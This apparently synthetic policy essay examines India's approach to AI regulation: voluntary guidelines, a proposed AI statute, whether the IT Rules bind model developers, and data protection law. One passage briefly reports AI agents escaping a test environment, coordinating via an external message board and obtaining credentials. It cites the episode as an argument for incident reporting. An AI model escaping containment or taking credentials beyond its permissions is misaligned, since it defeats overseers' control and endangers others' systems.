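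All seven foreign signatories that the Asia Group names had already promised more by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which cover assessing severe risks, setting thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and protecting unreleased model weights. Without new legislation, India could have asked these companies to report to its Safety Institute on the Seoul commitments, and asked its own developers to adopt them.

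Even the Seoul promises have had mixed results. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The Institute is an advocacy group, and the timing does not prove that the deadlines caused the changes, but it suggests that binding law abroad moved companies further than their pledges had.

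That finding can also support India's policy. A developer that tests a model to satisfy a European regulator usually sells the same model in India, so Indian users get some of the benefit without an Indian law. The Indian government would still have no right to see the test results.

### Reasons to wait

The committee feared that heavy compliance rules would slow an industry still in its "nascent stage". A large American company can hire lawyers and testers, but a start-up in Bengaluru may have neither, and the government was subsidising four start-ups to build Indian foundation models. This is a good argument against licensing AI products in general, but a much weaker one against duties that apply only to the most capable models, because lawmakers could set the threshold well above anything a small firm trains.

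Uncertainty about risk is a more serious reason. The committee wanted an Indian risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm", which India mostly lacks, and hoped the incident database would supply it. Laws based on foreign evidence could miss harms in India, where the committee was particularly worried about deepfakes of women and recommendation systems aimed at children. Waiting for evidence makes sense for common harms, but an incident database is less helpful for rare disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, because it might contain no useful evidence until one happens.

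Statutes also become outdated. The IT Act is more than two decades old, and the committee pointed out that its definition of an intermediary includes cyber cafés but leaves the position of modern AI systems unclear. The EU has had a similar problem with its much newer AI Act. Singh and colleagues note that the European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025. Parliament can partly avoid this problem by putting the lasting duty in an Act and the technical details in rules. The ageing of laws is also a reason to write a new one, since the committee was relying on the old IT Act to cover new harms.

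The committee found that few Indian officials have the technical background to assess an AI system they are buying, let alone supervise its maker. India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies, and a law that nobody is competent to enforce would give false comfort. I think this is the best reason to delay a statute, but it is also a reason to fund the Safety Institute quickly, which can be done without one.

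The government also had commercial and diplomatic reasons that the committee did not state. Companies announced more than $200 billion of AI investment around the summit, and India and the United States agreed a partnership in which both pledged regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction, according to the Asia Group. American officials at the summit rejected global AI governance outright. New duties aimed mainly at American companies would have been awkward to announce that week.

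### Sinha's criticism and the committee's reply

Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, argued two weeks after publication that the guidelines achieved little beyond giving India a framework to present at the summit. He wrote that the committee blamed weak enforcement of existing laws for much of the problem, then offered regulators only "homilies" about vigilance. It favoured graded liability but also warned against stifling innovation. He added that the guidelines specifically addressed only deepfakes, a politically sensitive subject, and not facial recognition in public services.

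Sinha is right about liability, where the committee left the difficult drafting to others. He is a little unfair to the incident database and oversight proposals, which are specific enough for a ministry to carry out. The committee conceded his broader complaint that nothing compels a company to cooperate, writing that "voluntary frameworks lack legal enforceability". The Press Information Bureau repeated the point in February.

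The committee answered that other pressures can work in the meantime. Companies would publish the results of their safety tests, competitors and civil society would report violations, auditors would certify systems, and parliamentary committees could question executives. Firms that adopted voluntary safeguards might get access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal immunity), government endorsement, technical help or venture capital. Voluntary measures would also provide evidence for binding rules, and sector regulators would enforce some of them once the industry matured.

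These rewards suit young Indian companies. OpenAI and Google have little use for introductions to investors or a government certificate, and the committee left out preference in government contracts, the reward most likely to interest them. Publicity may affect them more, but only if outsiders learn what went wrong inside the company.

The committee also did not set a date or level of harm at which voluntary measures would become mandatory. Its action plan listed new laws for emerging risks under "long-term". Seven months later, the IT minister said India needed such a law.

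## The case for a dedicated AI statute

In December 2025 the Indian government was still arguing against an AI law. S. Krishnan of MeitY told an industry meeting on 16 December that the government would avoid new AI legislation unless "absolutely necessary" (The Week, *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*, 2025). Three days later Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a horizontal AI law (one covering every sector) at that stage. He also confirmed that the 2025 guidelines created no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies (Press Information Bureau, 2025). By July 2026 Krishnan was saying the time had probably come for separate legislation.

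### How the government changed its position

The change was less sudden than these statements suggest. Two days before MeitY released its guidelines, the Financial Express (2025) ran the headline "New AI law to be modelled on IT Act". In February 2026, The Federal published *Centre plans new law to counter AI deepfake menace, says MeitY Secretary*, although Krishnan may have been referring to the rules on synthetic media, which were about to take effect.

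In April the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, a high-level body that coordinates ministries, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it, with members from the Indian Institutes of Technology and industry. The 2025 guidelines had recommended both. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that unnamed senior officials expected the group to push for a single legal framework for AI companies. They also expected it to concentrate public money on a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months. The group would therefore both promote AI and help design its regulation.

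In June Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told the Press Trust of India that AI needed a new law because Parliament had passed the IT Act for a very different world. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for privacy professionals, wondered whether he meant a chapter in the long-planned overhaul of that Act. That now seems unlikely because, according to Bose, Paladugu and Sharma (2026) in a commentary from Jindal Global Law School, the government has abandoned the Digital India Act, which was meant to replace the IT Act.

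Krishnan spoke next, at a cybersecurity event on 3 July. He said existing law had so far been adequate for problems such as deepfakes, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Bose and colleagues report him as saying that the current framework was not working, which is stronger than anything The Pioneer quotes. He declined to give a date, since officials can draft a bill but do not control when it comes out. On 9 July he said the ministry would consult stakeholder groups and begin drafting, according to a later *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026).

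Neither man has fully explained what changed between December and June. Krishnan came closest in an interview later in July, when he said that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now controlling access to certain frontier models. Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reported the remarks, including his warning that a "well-calibrated set of rules" would take time. Bose and colleagues suspect that Mythos, Anthropic's flaw-finding model, made India realise it had no part in writing the rules while others did. The timing fits, because Indian cybersecurity and financial regulators issued warnings about such models between April and June. But officials were already discussing a single framework in April, so Mythos may only have hastened the decision.

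On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. He also said that "AI cannot be regulated by just having a law", and that India would take a "techno-legal" approach, which combines legal duties with technical tools and gives industry a large part in applying them (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). On 23 October he told a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation, but said only that the paper would come "in the coming weeks" (EconoTimes, 2026, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*).

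The 30-day deadline for the consultation paper passed on 7 November, and the paper had still not appeared by 6 December. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models, amid global concern over AI and encryption. That may be the real reason, but the government's committee on AI and copyright has missed a similar deadline without that excuse. It finished one working paper in December 2025 and promised another within two months, but had not prepared it by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

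### What the law may contain

The government has not released a draft bill. Most of the detail comes from an Indian Express report of 22 July, which was based on what the newspaper "has learnt" rather than on an announcement. Vision IAS's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026) and Anantam IAS's *India's Emerging AI Law* (2026) summarise that report; both firms coach candidates for the civil service examination. Outsiders have added proposals, including Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, and Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, both in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026).

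| Element | Standing |
|---|---|
| Safety and security, deepfakes, a "human-first" approach, retraining of workers, inclusion | Announced by Vaishnaw on 8 October, as themes without duties |
| Human oversight across AI systems and their uses | Urged by Vaishnaw on 23 October, without wording |
| One framework for all firms that offer AI in India, including makers of language models | Reported from unnamed officials, April |
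| Limits on how independently AI agents act and what data they keep | Reported from unnamed officials, July |
| Consent for synthetic use of a person's face or voice | Reported from unnamed officials, July |
| Liability rules for AI models | Reported from unnamed officials, July |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Reported from unnamed officials, April and July |
| An independent regulator that can demand tests and delay releases | Proposed by Padmanabhuni |
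| Binding rules for firms that deploy AI, voluntary ones for model makers | Proposed by Mangalwedhe |
| Evaluation before deployment and incident reports afterwards | Proposed by Anantam IAS |

The limits on agents are the newest idea for Indian law. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent can plan a series of steps, log in to other software and make a payment with little supervision. MeitY is reportedly looking at how much an agent may do on its own, and whether it may keep and reuse data after a task ends. An agent that books a hospital appointment might retain the patient's diagnosis and use it in an unrelated task. Singapore's framework for agents is one possible model. Anantam IAS suggests controls such as spending caps, logins that expire, and a person's approval before any irreversible action.

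The labelling duty in force since February lets viewers know that a video of an actor praising a mattress is synthetic. A consent rule would also require the advertiser to get the actor's permission before cloning her face or voice.

Liability is harder because section 79 protects companies that carry other people's content, while a chatbot generates its own. If an Indian lender builds a credit assistant on an American model and the assistant wrongly rejects applicants, the lender, the model's developer and perhaps a software firm in between have all contributed. MeitY has reportedly asked two private-sector legal experts to prepare separate liability frameworks. Officials also want sandboxes and plan to consult the Reserve Bank and SEBI about running them in finance and public services.

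Limits on agents come closest to one of the four frontier duties, reducing risks, although the business that installs the agent would be responsible for many of the controls. Neither Vaishnaw's remarks nor the reported plans include the other three, which are testing models for dangerous capabilities, reporting serious incidents and protecting weights from theft. The heading "safety and security" is broad enough to cover all three. So far, only outsiders have asked for mandatory tests and incident reports.

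The Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill 2025, which the law firm Altacit covers in a guide for start-ups, is a private member's bill and not part of the ministry's plan.

### What a statute could do that rules cannot

Suppose the government wanted a developer to test each new model for its ability to attack a power grid, hand over the results before launch, and fix any problems found. Padmanabhuni wants "an independent regulator with actual teeth" that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. He is a testing specialist and would presumably gain work from such a law, but the powers he lists are roughly the ones the government would need. The case for a new statute depends partly on how many of them MeitY could create under the IT Act, without going to Parliament.

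The central government could not use its rule-making power under the Information Technology Act to require developers to test software before release. The only promising route is the due diligence that section 79 requires of intermediaries. A developer that sold its model only through a programming interface could argue that it was not an intermediary. If that failed, it could ask a court to strike down the rule for going beyond the Act, as the Bombay High Court did with the rule providing for a government fact-check unit. Parliament could avoid both arguments by passing one section that states which developers it covers and what they must do.

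The government clearly cannot raise penalties by rule either, because section 45 of the Act fixes the small penalty. Only Parliament can set a large fine for releasing an untested model.

MeitY could go part of the way toward creating an AI regulator without a new statute. In 2022 it used the IT Rules to set up committees that hear users' appeals against platforms, so it could presumably set up one for AI. But it could not give that committee powers that the IT Act does not contain, such as ordering a company to withdraw a model from sale.

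The argument for a statute is weakest on access to documents, because CERT-In's power to demand information already gives the government a reasonable claim, at least on paper, to see a developer's cyberattack tests. But CERT-In handles cyber incidents, and the government would struggle to use its powers to get tests of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon. An explicit power would settle that, and would also matter when something went wrong abroad. Business Standard describes an episode in which AI agents broke out of a test environment, coordinated through an external message board and obtained credentials linked to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI disclosed six other cases of unexpected behaviour in September. Unless a case falls within CERT-In's powers, India has no general right to learn of such events and depends on the company choosing to publish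 them.

The remaining difference is that a bill, unlike a rule, must be debated and passed by a majority in Parliament before it binds anyone. Members have had some preparation for that debate, because Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology (2026) presented its report *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* on 30 March.

Companies might also gain from a statute, because the government has already intervened in a product launch without one. WhatsApp announced optional usernames on 29 June 2026. MeitY feared that fraudsters would exploit them, gave the company three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under section 79, and asked it to delay the Indian launch until the ministry had finished consulting. Nadkarni writes that the episode raised the question of whether officials were using safe harbour as a product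 approval system. A licensing law would at least have to state the grounds for a delay, and could set a deadline and allow an appeal.

A statute would be slow to take full effect. Parliament passed the DPDP Act in 2023, and Nadkarni expects it to take full effect on 13 May 2027. On the same timetable, an AI Act passed in 2027 would do so in about 2031. A court could still strike down the duty, as happened with section 66A.

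### Objections and replies

Bose and colleagues think a statute on this scale would come too early, because Indian companies are still mostly experimenting with AI. They also worry that it would add to overlapping regulation. The data protection law and the Competition Commission already both regulate how companies collect and use data, and a Digital Competition Bill may add more rules. Bose and colleagues would leave AI to the regulators of each sector, who know their own field.

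The objection that an AI statute would duplicate existing rules is persuasive for AI in lending or insurance. It is less persuasive for the general-purpose models underneath, which no sector regulator supervises. A short Act that covered only the developers of the most capable models would duplicate very little. The reported plans are more open to the objection because they lean towards sandboxes, which the Reserve Bank and SEBI already run, and deepfakes, which the IT Rules already cover.

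The government itself used to object to a statute, consistently warning against "premature codification", or writing definitions into law before the technology has settled, according to Mondaq's *India's multilayered, decentralised and principle-driven AI governance framework*. Officials have since run into this problem, if the ministry's explanation for its late consultation paper is right. The definitions are difficult to write. A threshold based on model size would be simple to apply, but Anantam IAS points out that an agent's risk also depends on its permissions, how long it runs and what it can reach. A small model with access to a bank's payment system could do more damage than a much larger one without it.

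The usual remedy is to leave the thresholds to rules that the ministry can revise, but this gives the ministry back much of the discretion that a statute was supposed to limit. Parliament can narrow that discretion by fixing in the Act the kinds of harm that count and by requiring the ministry to publish and consult on each change.

#### Content control

Civil liberties groups have good reason to distrust "safety" as a ground for regulation. MeitY's 2024 permission clause followed a chatbot's answer about the prime minister, and the themes Vaishnaw announced in October listed deepfakes alongside AI safety, according to Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026). An official with the power to delay an unsafe model could also delay a model for political reasons, and a company would find an order backed by statute harder to refuse than the letter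 of March 2024.

A consent rule for synthetic likenesses carries a similar danger, because without an exception for satire or journalism it would let a politician forbid even an obvious parody. On 5 August the Bombay High Court used existing law to order platforms to remove identified deepfakes that falsely linked a Union minister, Nitin Gadkari, and his family to wrongdoing over an ethanol-blending programme, as Nadkarni describes. The court also asked why people had to sue before platforms would act on clearly abusive material, which is a fair argument for some quicker statutory remedy.

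The usual reply is that an Act could be drafted to keep the two subjects separate. It could limit the power to delay a release to a short list of severe harms, such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure, leave speech to other laws, and give the decision to a body independent of the ministry. No reports indicate that officials plan an independent body, so this reply depends on a text nobody has seen. But the ministry already pressures platforms over content, under looser limits than a well-drafted Act would set. Whether a statute made matters better or worse would depend largely on the clauses that limit the power to delay releases and assign it to a decision-maker.

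#### Who would bear the burden

Mangalwedhe's objection is the most specific to India, which he calls "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". He argues that a blanket law would fall on start-ups and on global capability centres, the Indian offices where multinationals do technology and back-office work. Nadkarni cites an industry count of 2,117 such centres with about 2.36 million staff. He would bind companies that use AI in hiring, credit, insurance and public services, and keep the rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains at frontier scale or a deployed system causes systemic harm in India.

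Padmanabhuni replies that foreign models bring risks whether or not India ever builds its own, and that someone should test how they handle Indian languages, accents, castes and religions. Like Mangalwedhe, he would leave low-risk products under voluntary standards, and both want India to be able to test AI systems independently. They disagree about foundation models. Mangalwedhe's trigger is flawed here, because a rule that waits for systemic harm arrives after the first disaster. A bank can check how an assistant treats its borrowers, but it has neither the access nor the skill to find out whether the underlying model can write a cyberweapon.

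To spare Indian firms, a threshold would need to be set well above the level of the twenty Indian language models that the government has selected for its IndiaAI Mission. A new regulator would be tempted to start with Indian developers because it could reach them most easily.

The harder part of the objection is that foreign developers might not comply. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports a precedent that Krishnan described at the same July event where he called for a new law. India has a registration system for providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location and traffic, but many providers serve Indian customers from abroad without registering. Krishnan also said that the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores after people used them to disable battery-powered vehicles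 remotely. Pressure on an app store can take a product off Indian phones, but it does not give the regulator the developer's test results.

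## Do the IT Rules bind the makers of AI models?

It is unclear whether the IT Rules cover the companies that make AI models. If they do, a new statute is less urgent. MeitY's rules on synthetic media, in force since 20 February 2026, come closest to covering them. These rules place duties on services that let people generate realistic images, audio and video, and several frontier developers offer such services. But the duties apply only to intermediaries, and lawyers disagree about whether a company is an intermediary when its own model produces the content.

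### The February 2026 amendment

MeitY notified the amendment on 10 February and gave companies ten days to comply. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes*, a law firm's analysis, warned that platforms might struggle to deploy detection tools and train moderators in that time. The ministry also seems to have drafted the amendment in a hurry. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published six days after the rules took effect, corrected a passage that cited India's code of criminal procedure but not its penal code.

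The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", which means audio, images or video created or altered by computer. The material must appear authentic and portray a person or event so realistically that people are likely to mistake it for the real thing. This includes a cloned voice or a photograph of a politician at a rally that never took place, but not a cartoon of the politician.

MeitY excluded three kinds of work from the definition:

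- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or compression, that does not misrepresent the original;
- good-faith preparation of documents, presentations and teaching materials;
- changes that only improve accessibility, translation or searchability, such as subtitles.

The second exclusion does not protect anyone who makes a false document. Nishith Desai Associates treat forged certificates and identity cards as unlawful synthetic content. The drafting is less clear, because a forged degree certificate portrays no event and perhaps no person, so it may not meet the definition.

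The definition mentions only audio and visual material, so text is outside it. Nishith Desai Associates point out that MeitY confirmed this in its published questions and answers on the amendment. A copy of those answers, MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, carries a warning that they are not a legal document.

An intermediary whose service helps users create or share synthetic media has four main duties. It must warn users that they can lose their accounts and be prosecuted over unlawful synthetic media. It must use reasonable technical measures, including automated tools, to stop people from making or sharing such material. It must prominently label the synthetic media it does allow. Where technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata, including a unique identifier, and it must not let users remove them. The identifier leads back to the computer system that made the item, according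 to AZB & Partners, so investigators could trace a fake video to a particular service and ask that service who requested it.

Nanda (2026), in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, quotes the four kinds of content that services must try to block: sexual abuse material, along with obscene or privacy-invading content; false documents; content about preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition; and deceptive portrayals of people or events. Nanda, a law student at the National Law School in Bengaluru, objects that the last category requires only a likelihood of deception, with no proof of harm, and could catch satire. He also objects that a service may have to reveal a user's identity to a victim who complains, without a judge or official checking the complaint. The version of the ministry's guidance on the government portal Vikaspedia, *The Information Technology (Intermediary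 Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, promises "due process" before disclosure but does not describe the procedure.

Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India have extra duties. Before publishing anything, they must ask the uploader whether it is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label it if it is synthetic. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled or unlawful synthetic media through has failed in its due diligence. Nishith Desai Associates think it is unclear whether a platform could lose its immunity because of a detector's honest mistake, and they expect platforms to label too much as a result. These duties apply to services that mainly connect users with one another, so they would not cover an ordinary chatbot, however many users it had.

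MeitY shortened the deadlines for removing all unlawful content, synthetic or not. The limit for obeying a court order or a reasoned notice from a senior authorised officer fell from 36 hours to three, and the limit for complaints about nudity, sexual content or impersonation fell from 24 hours to two. For other complaints seeking the removal of unlawful content, it fell from 72 hours to 36, and for general grievances from 15 days to seven. Nanda argues that nobody can meet such deadlines without automated screening, which works poorly on parody and Indian languages.

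The sanctions are the same as for the older duties. Outlook India's *Generative AI Safe Harbour Status Dependent on Function* reports that, according to the government, firms that break the rules lose their safe harbour and face prosecution under existing laws.

### Changes from the October 2025 draft

| Subject | Draft of October 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Any information that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true" | Realistic audio, images and video that portray a person or event |
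| Text | Covered | Outside |
| Exclusions | None | Three |
| Label | At least 10% of the image, or the first 10% of an audio clip | Prominent, with no fixed size |
| Services | Those that help users create or alter synthetic media | Also those that help users publish or share it |

MeitY addressed the most practical objections to its draft. Agrawal (2025), in *Unpacking MeitY's Proposed IT Rules Amendments*, had complained that the draft would require watermarks on holiday photographs with an Instagram filter and on medical scans sharpened by software. The final definition and its exclusions leave out most such cases.

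The change in which services the rule covers has had less attention, though it matters more for AI developers. The draft's labelling duty applied only to services that help people create synthetic media, so, as the litigator Agrawal pointed out, it could work only if the makers of generative AI were intermediaries. The final rule also covers services that carry synthetic media, which Nishith Desai Associates expect to include messaging apps and cloud storage. The companies that run these are clearly intermediaries, so the rule would still bind many companies even if a court decided that AI developers were not intermediaries.

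### Is a chatbot an intermediary?

Under the IT Act, anyone who receives, stores or passes on an electronic record for somebody else, or provides a service connected with that record, is an intermediary for it. A company can therefore be an intermediary for one record and not for another. The Act's examples include web hosts, search engines and online marketplaces.

Suppose a user in Pune asks a chatbot whether a local builder has been convicted of a crime, and it wrongly replies that the builder went to prison for fraud. The developer is fairly clearly an intermediary for the question, because the question is the user's own record, which the developer receives and stores. Agrawal argues that the reply is a separate record, and that a system which generates a record is not storing or passing on somebody else's. He thinks the Act was written for conduits that carry other people's records.

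The developer could reply that answering a question is a service with respect to that question. This part of the definition, which Agrawal does not quote, provides the best textual argument for treating chatbots as intermediaries. The Act lists search engines, which also respond to questions, as intermediaries, although they mostly point to pages that other people wrote.

Even a developer that won this argument would have to qualify for immunity. The user starts the exchange and receives the reply, so the chatbot may pass two of section 79's tests. It fails the test of not selecting or modifying the content, because the model generates every word. Section 79 also covers only third-party information, and a third party is hard to identify here. The accusation against the builder did not come from the user, and it may not have come from any website either.

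The nearest Indian precedent Agrawal cites is *Google LLC v. DRS Logistics*, a case about Google's advertising business. On his account, the Delhi High Court denied Google safe harbour because the company designed and ran the software that selected which advertisements appeared, even though the process was automatic. A model that writes content has a more active role than software that ranks advertisements. The government's September 2026 challenge to Meta over advertisements raises a related point.

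Agrawal also makes the case for the developer, suggesting that a model keeps learning from its users after release, so the company does not control its later output and should not be responsible for it as a publisher would be. This account of the technology is doubtful, because developers generally fix a model's weights before release, and conversations do not change them unless the company later chooses to train on those conversations. It would be more accurate to argue that the company cannot predict individual answers and does not read them first. But the test in section 79 is whether the company selects or modifies the information, and it can do that through software without foreseeing each result.

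The purpose of the immunity also counts against developers. Manish Mohta, the founder of Learningspiral.ai, told Outlook Business for its article *What Is Safe Harbour and Why Is India Rethinking It* that Parliament created the immunity to protect platforms from liability for what their users produce. The builder in Pune, however, is complaining about something the company's own product made up.

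Other uses are harder to classify. If the user writes a defamatory letter about the builder and asks the chatbot to translate it into Marathi, the model supplies the wording but not the accusation. On a strict reading, the developer loses the immunity because it has modified the letter. But it has contributed much less than in the first example, so a court might well be reluctant to treat the two cases alike.

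### What the government has said

Because the IT Act was unclear about modern AI systems, *India AI Governance Guidelines* recommended that the government update the rules for classifying digital platforms to describe the functions, duties and liability of the different companies involved in an AI product. MeitY amended its rules three months later without making this change. It kept the word "intermediary", which it has no power to redefine.

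In Parliament's 2026 Monsoon Session, opposition MP Manish Tewari asked whether generative AI tools and chatbots were intermediaries and whether the government would write dedicated rules. The government replied on 29 July that the answer "depends upon the nature of the service provided" and on the functions the service performs, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules*. It then described the duties that the February amendment places on intermediaries.

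The reply is legally sound, since the Act defines intermediaries by what they do with particular records. But it does not help a developer decide whether to comply, because the government did not apply the test to any actual service. A ministerial answer also would not bind a court.

MeitY's conduct suggests that it prefers to treat AI services on social platforms as covered by the rules. According to Supreme Court Observer, in January 2026 it threatened X with the loss of its immunity over sexual images made by Grok, X's chatbot. That threat assumes X had immunity to lose. It is easier to apply the rules to a platform that hosts other people's posts than to a company that offers only a chatbot.

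### The catch in either classification

A developer could have the duties of an intermediary without its immunity, because the definition of an intermediary and the conditions for immunity are separate tests.

| Legal position of the developer | Do the IT Rules apply? | Does it have immunity? | What it risks by ignoring the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary that meets the conditions of section 79 | Yes | Yes | Losing the immunity |
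| Intermediary whose model selects or modifies content | Yes | No | The small general penalty in section 45 |
| Not an intermediary for what its model produces | No | No | Nothing under the rules; it answers for its output under ordinary law |

In the middle row, MeitY's rules would formally bind the developer, but their main sanction, loss of immunity, would have no effect because the developer never had immunity. For a service that composes its own answers, the text of section 79 makes this outcome at least as likely as the one in the first row.

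A developer that is sued will want to count as an intermediary, because intermediaries can claim immunity. It may prefer not to count as one when MeitY asks about its compliance, because intermediaries must follow the due diligence rules. It cannot easily hold both positions. Developers therefore have a practical reason to follow the rules while the law is unclear, since a record of compliance keeps the immunity defence available.

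The duty to screen content also complicates a platform's immunity under section 79. Nanda and Agrawal both argue that the section was meant for passive companies, and that a platform that examines and blocks its users' content is no longer passive. Under MeitY's rules, a platform does not lose its immunity by removing content to comply with them. Nanda doubts that a rule can guarantee this if the Act does not. Even if it can, the protection covers a company that takes down a user's deepfake but not one whose model generated the offending material.

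A developer in the third row has no immunity, so it could face the builder's defamation claim directly, and the prospect of many such claims might make it more careful than the IT Rules would. But a claim requires a victim and an injury, so nobody can sue over a dangerous capability that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Three products under the rules

MeitY evidently had image generators in mind. If a user asks a developer's app for a realistic photograph of a state minister taking a bribe, and the developer is an intermediary, it must have measures in place to refuse, because the picture would deceive people about a real person. It may produce a realistic photograph of an imaginary street accident for a road-safety campaign, but it must label the picture and embed the identifier. If the campaign then posts the picture on Instagram, Meta must ask whether it is synthetic and check the answer,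 which the embedded data will make easier. The developer could argue that it is not an intermediary because the picture is its own work, but that would make it the author of any fake that got through, so most companies would rather add the label.

The synthetic media duties do not cover a text chatbot, however convincing its false statements are. If it is an intermediary, the general duties still apply, including quarterly notices to users, complaint handling and reasonable efforts against unlawful content. The removal deadlines are hard to apply to a chatbot. An officer can order a platform to remove a particular post within three hours, and the post is then gone. If an officer orders a chatbot's developer to remove the false statement about the builder, the company can delete it from one user's history, but the model may repeat it to the next person who asks. Preventing that would take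 a filter or further training, and the rules do not clearly require either for text.

Many chatbots also speak aloud. A cloned voice of a known actor would be synthetic media under the ministry's examples. A generic synthetic voice probably would not be, because it portrays nobody in particular, but the definition is loose enough that someone could argue otherwise.

The hardest case is a model sold only through a programming interface. For example, a Bengaluru start-up's photo app might send each request to an American developer's image model and display the result. The start-up runs the service, has the users and can remove their pictures, so it is the obvious company for the ministry to approach. On one reading, the rules also reach the developer, because it receives and processes records for the start-up, much as a web host does, and its model helps people create synthetic media. But most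 of the duties assume a relationship with the people who make and post the content. The developer can suspend only the start-up's account, and it may never learn who asked for a picture.

The developer could perform the technical duties, such as refusing forbidden requests and embedding the identifier before the image leaves its servers. The start-up could demand these by contract to protect its position, and would probably succeed if large numbers of Indian customers wanted the same thing. A single small customer would have to accept the developer's standard terms or find another model. The ministry would have much weaker grounds for regulating the developer if it had published the model's weights and the start-up ran them itself, because the developer would then be handling no Indian records.

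### What the amendment contributes to safety

The February amendment does not require companies to evaluate a model, although a company might test its image filter to show that its technical measures are reasonable.

The amendment does most to reduce risk through its requirement to block synthetic media about explosives and weapons. This safeguard against one kind of misuse is narrow, since it does not cover text or computer code, and a schematic diagram may not be realistic enough to count. By the spring, Indian regulators were warning about skill at breaking into computers, which mostly takes the form of text.

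An intermediary must tell its users that it may report certain crimes, such as child sexual abuse, to the authorities. Nishith Desai Associates note that the underlying reporting duties already existed. These duties concern what users do with a service, so they would not require a developer to report that its model had deceived its testers.

The amendment does not mention model weights, so any duty to secure them would have to come from the older provisions of the IT Rules on computer security. A developer that is not an intermediary is not bound by those provisions either, but CERT-In's separate powers under the IT Act do not depend on whether it is one.

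### What would settle the question

A court could settle the classification in an ordinary lawsuit. If the builder sued and the developer pleaded section 79, the judge would have to decide whether the false conviction was third-party information and whether the model had selected it. A Supreme Court ruling would bind courts throughout India, while a High Court's would bind only the courts under it. The pending case between the news agency ANI and OpenAI may not settle this, since it is about copyright and jurisdiction.

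Whichever row of the table a ruling placed developers in, they would have no duty to test their models, because no row includes one.

Agrawal argues convincingly that another amendment to the IT Rules cannot settle whether they bind AI developers, because Parliament defined "intermediary" in the Act and a ministry like MeitY cannot enlarge that definition by rule. Parliament could add generative AI services to the definition, but it would then have to say whether they also get immunity for what they generate. If it excluded them from the definition, they would be liable for their output but free of the due diligence rules.

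A cleaner amendment would create a separate category for companies that develop or supply AI models, with its own duties and a fine for breaking them. Enforcement would then no longer depend on an immunity the company may not have. The committee's proposal to reclassify platforms would be a step toward this. For harmful output, Agrawal suggests asking whether the developer took every feasible step to prevent it, weighing the cost of prevention against the gravity and likelihood of the harm, as in product liability cases. Lawmakers would have to write the four frontier duties separately, because they apply before any harmful output exists.

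The November 2026 proposal to make platforms liable for content their algorithms promote would also leave open whether the IT Rules bind the makers of AI models. Business Standard reported that the same changes would let users seek faster removal of deepfakes. If the government narrowed safe harbour without adding a direct penalty, it would weaken the IT Rules, because a company with less immunity has less to lose by ignoring them. SFLC.in (2026), citing the Indian Express, listed some form of advance notice to the government about products among the ideas under discussion. For AI models, advance notice could lead to a duty to evaluate, but the reported talks were mainly about social media.

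## Does data protection law create safety duties?

The IT Rules apply only to intermediaries, but the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) applies to any "data fiduciary", meaning a person or company that decides why and how to process personal data. Personal data is any data about an identifiable individual. A developer that stores its users' names and conversations is clearly a data fiduciary, regardless of who a court thinks wrote the chatbot's answers.

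The Act also allows fines of up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion, roughly $25 million), which is 25,000 times the general penalty in section 45 of the IT Act. The Act is probably the strongest binding law that officials can cite when they say India already regulates AI. But its main duties do not start until May 2027, and they concern personal data, so they apply to a dangerous model only when it mishandles that data.

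### What is in force in December 2026

Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, and the government began bringing it into force in November 2025, when it published MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025). The stages below come from those rules and the official text of the statute, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023).

| Date | What takes effect |
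|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board, the power to make rules, and a change to the Right to Information Act that exempts personal information from disclosure |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, Indian companies whose platforms let people give, review and withdraw consent |
| 13 May 2027 | Everything else, including the duties on companies, the rights of individuals, the reach abroad, the exemptions and the fines |

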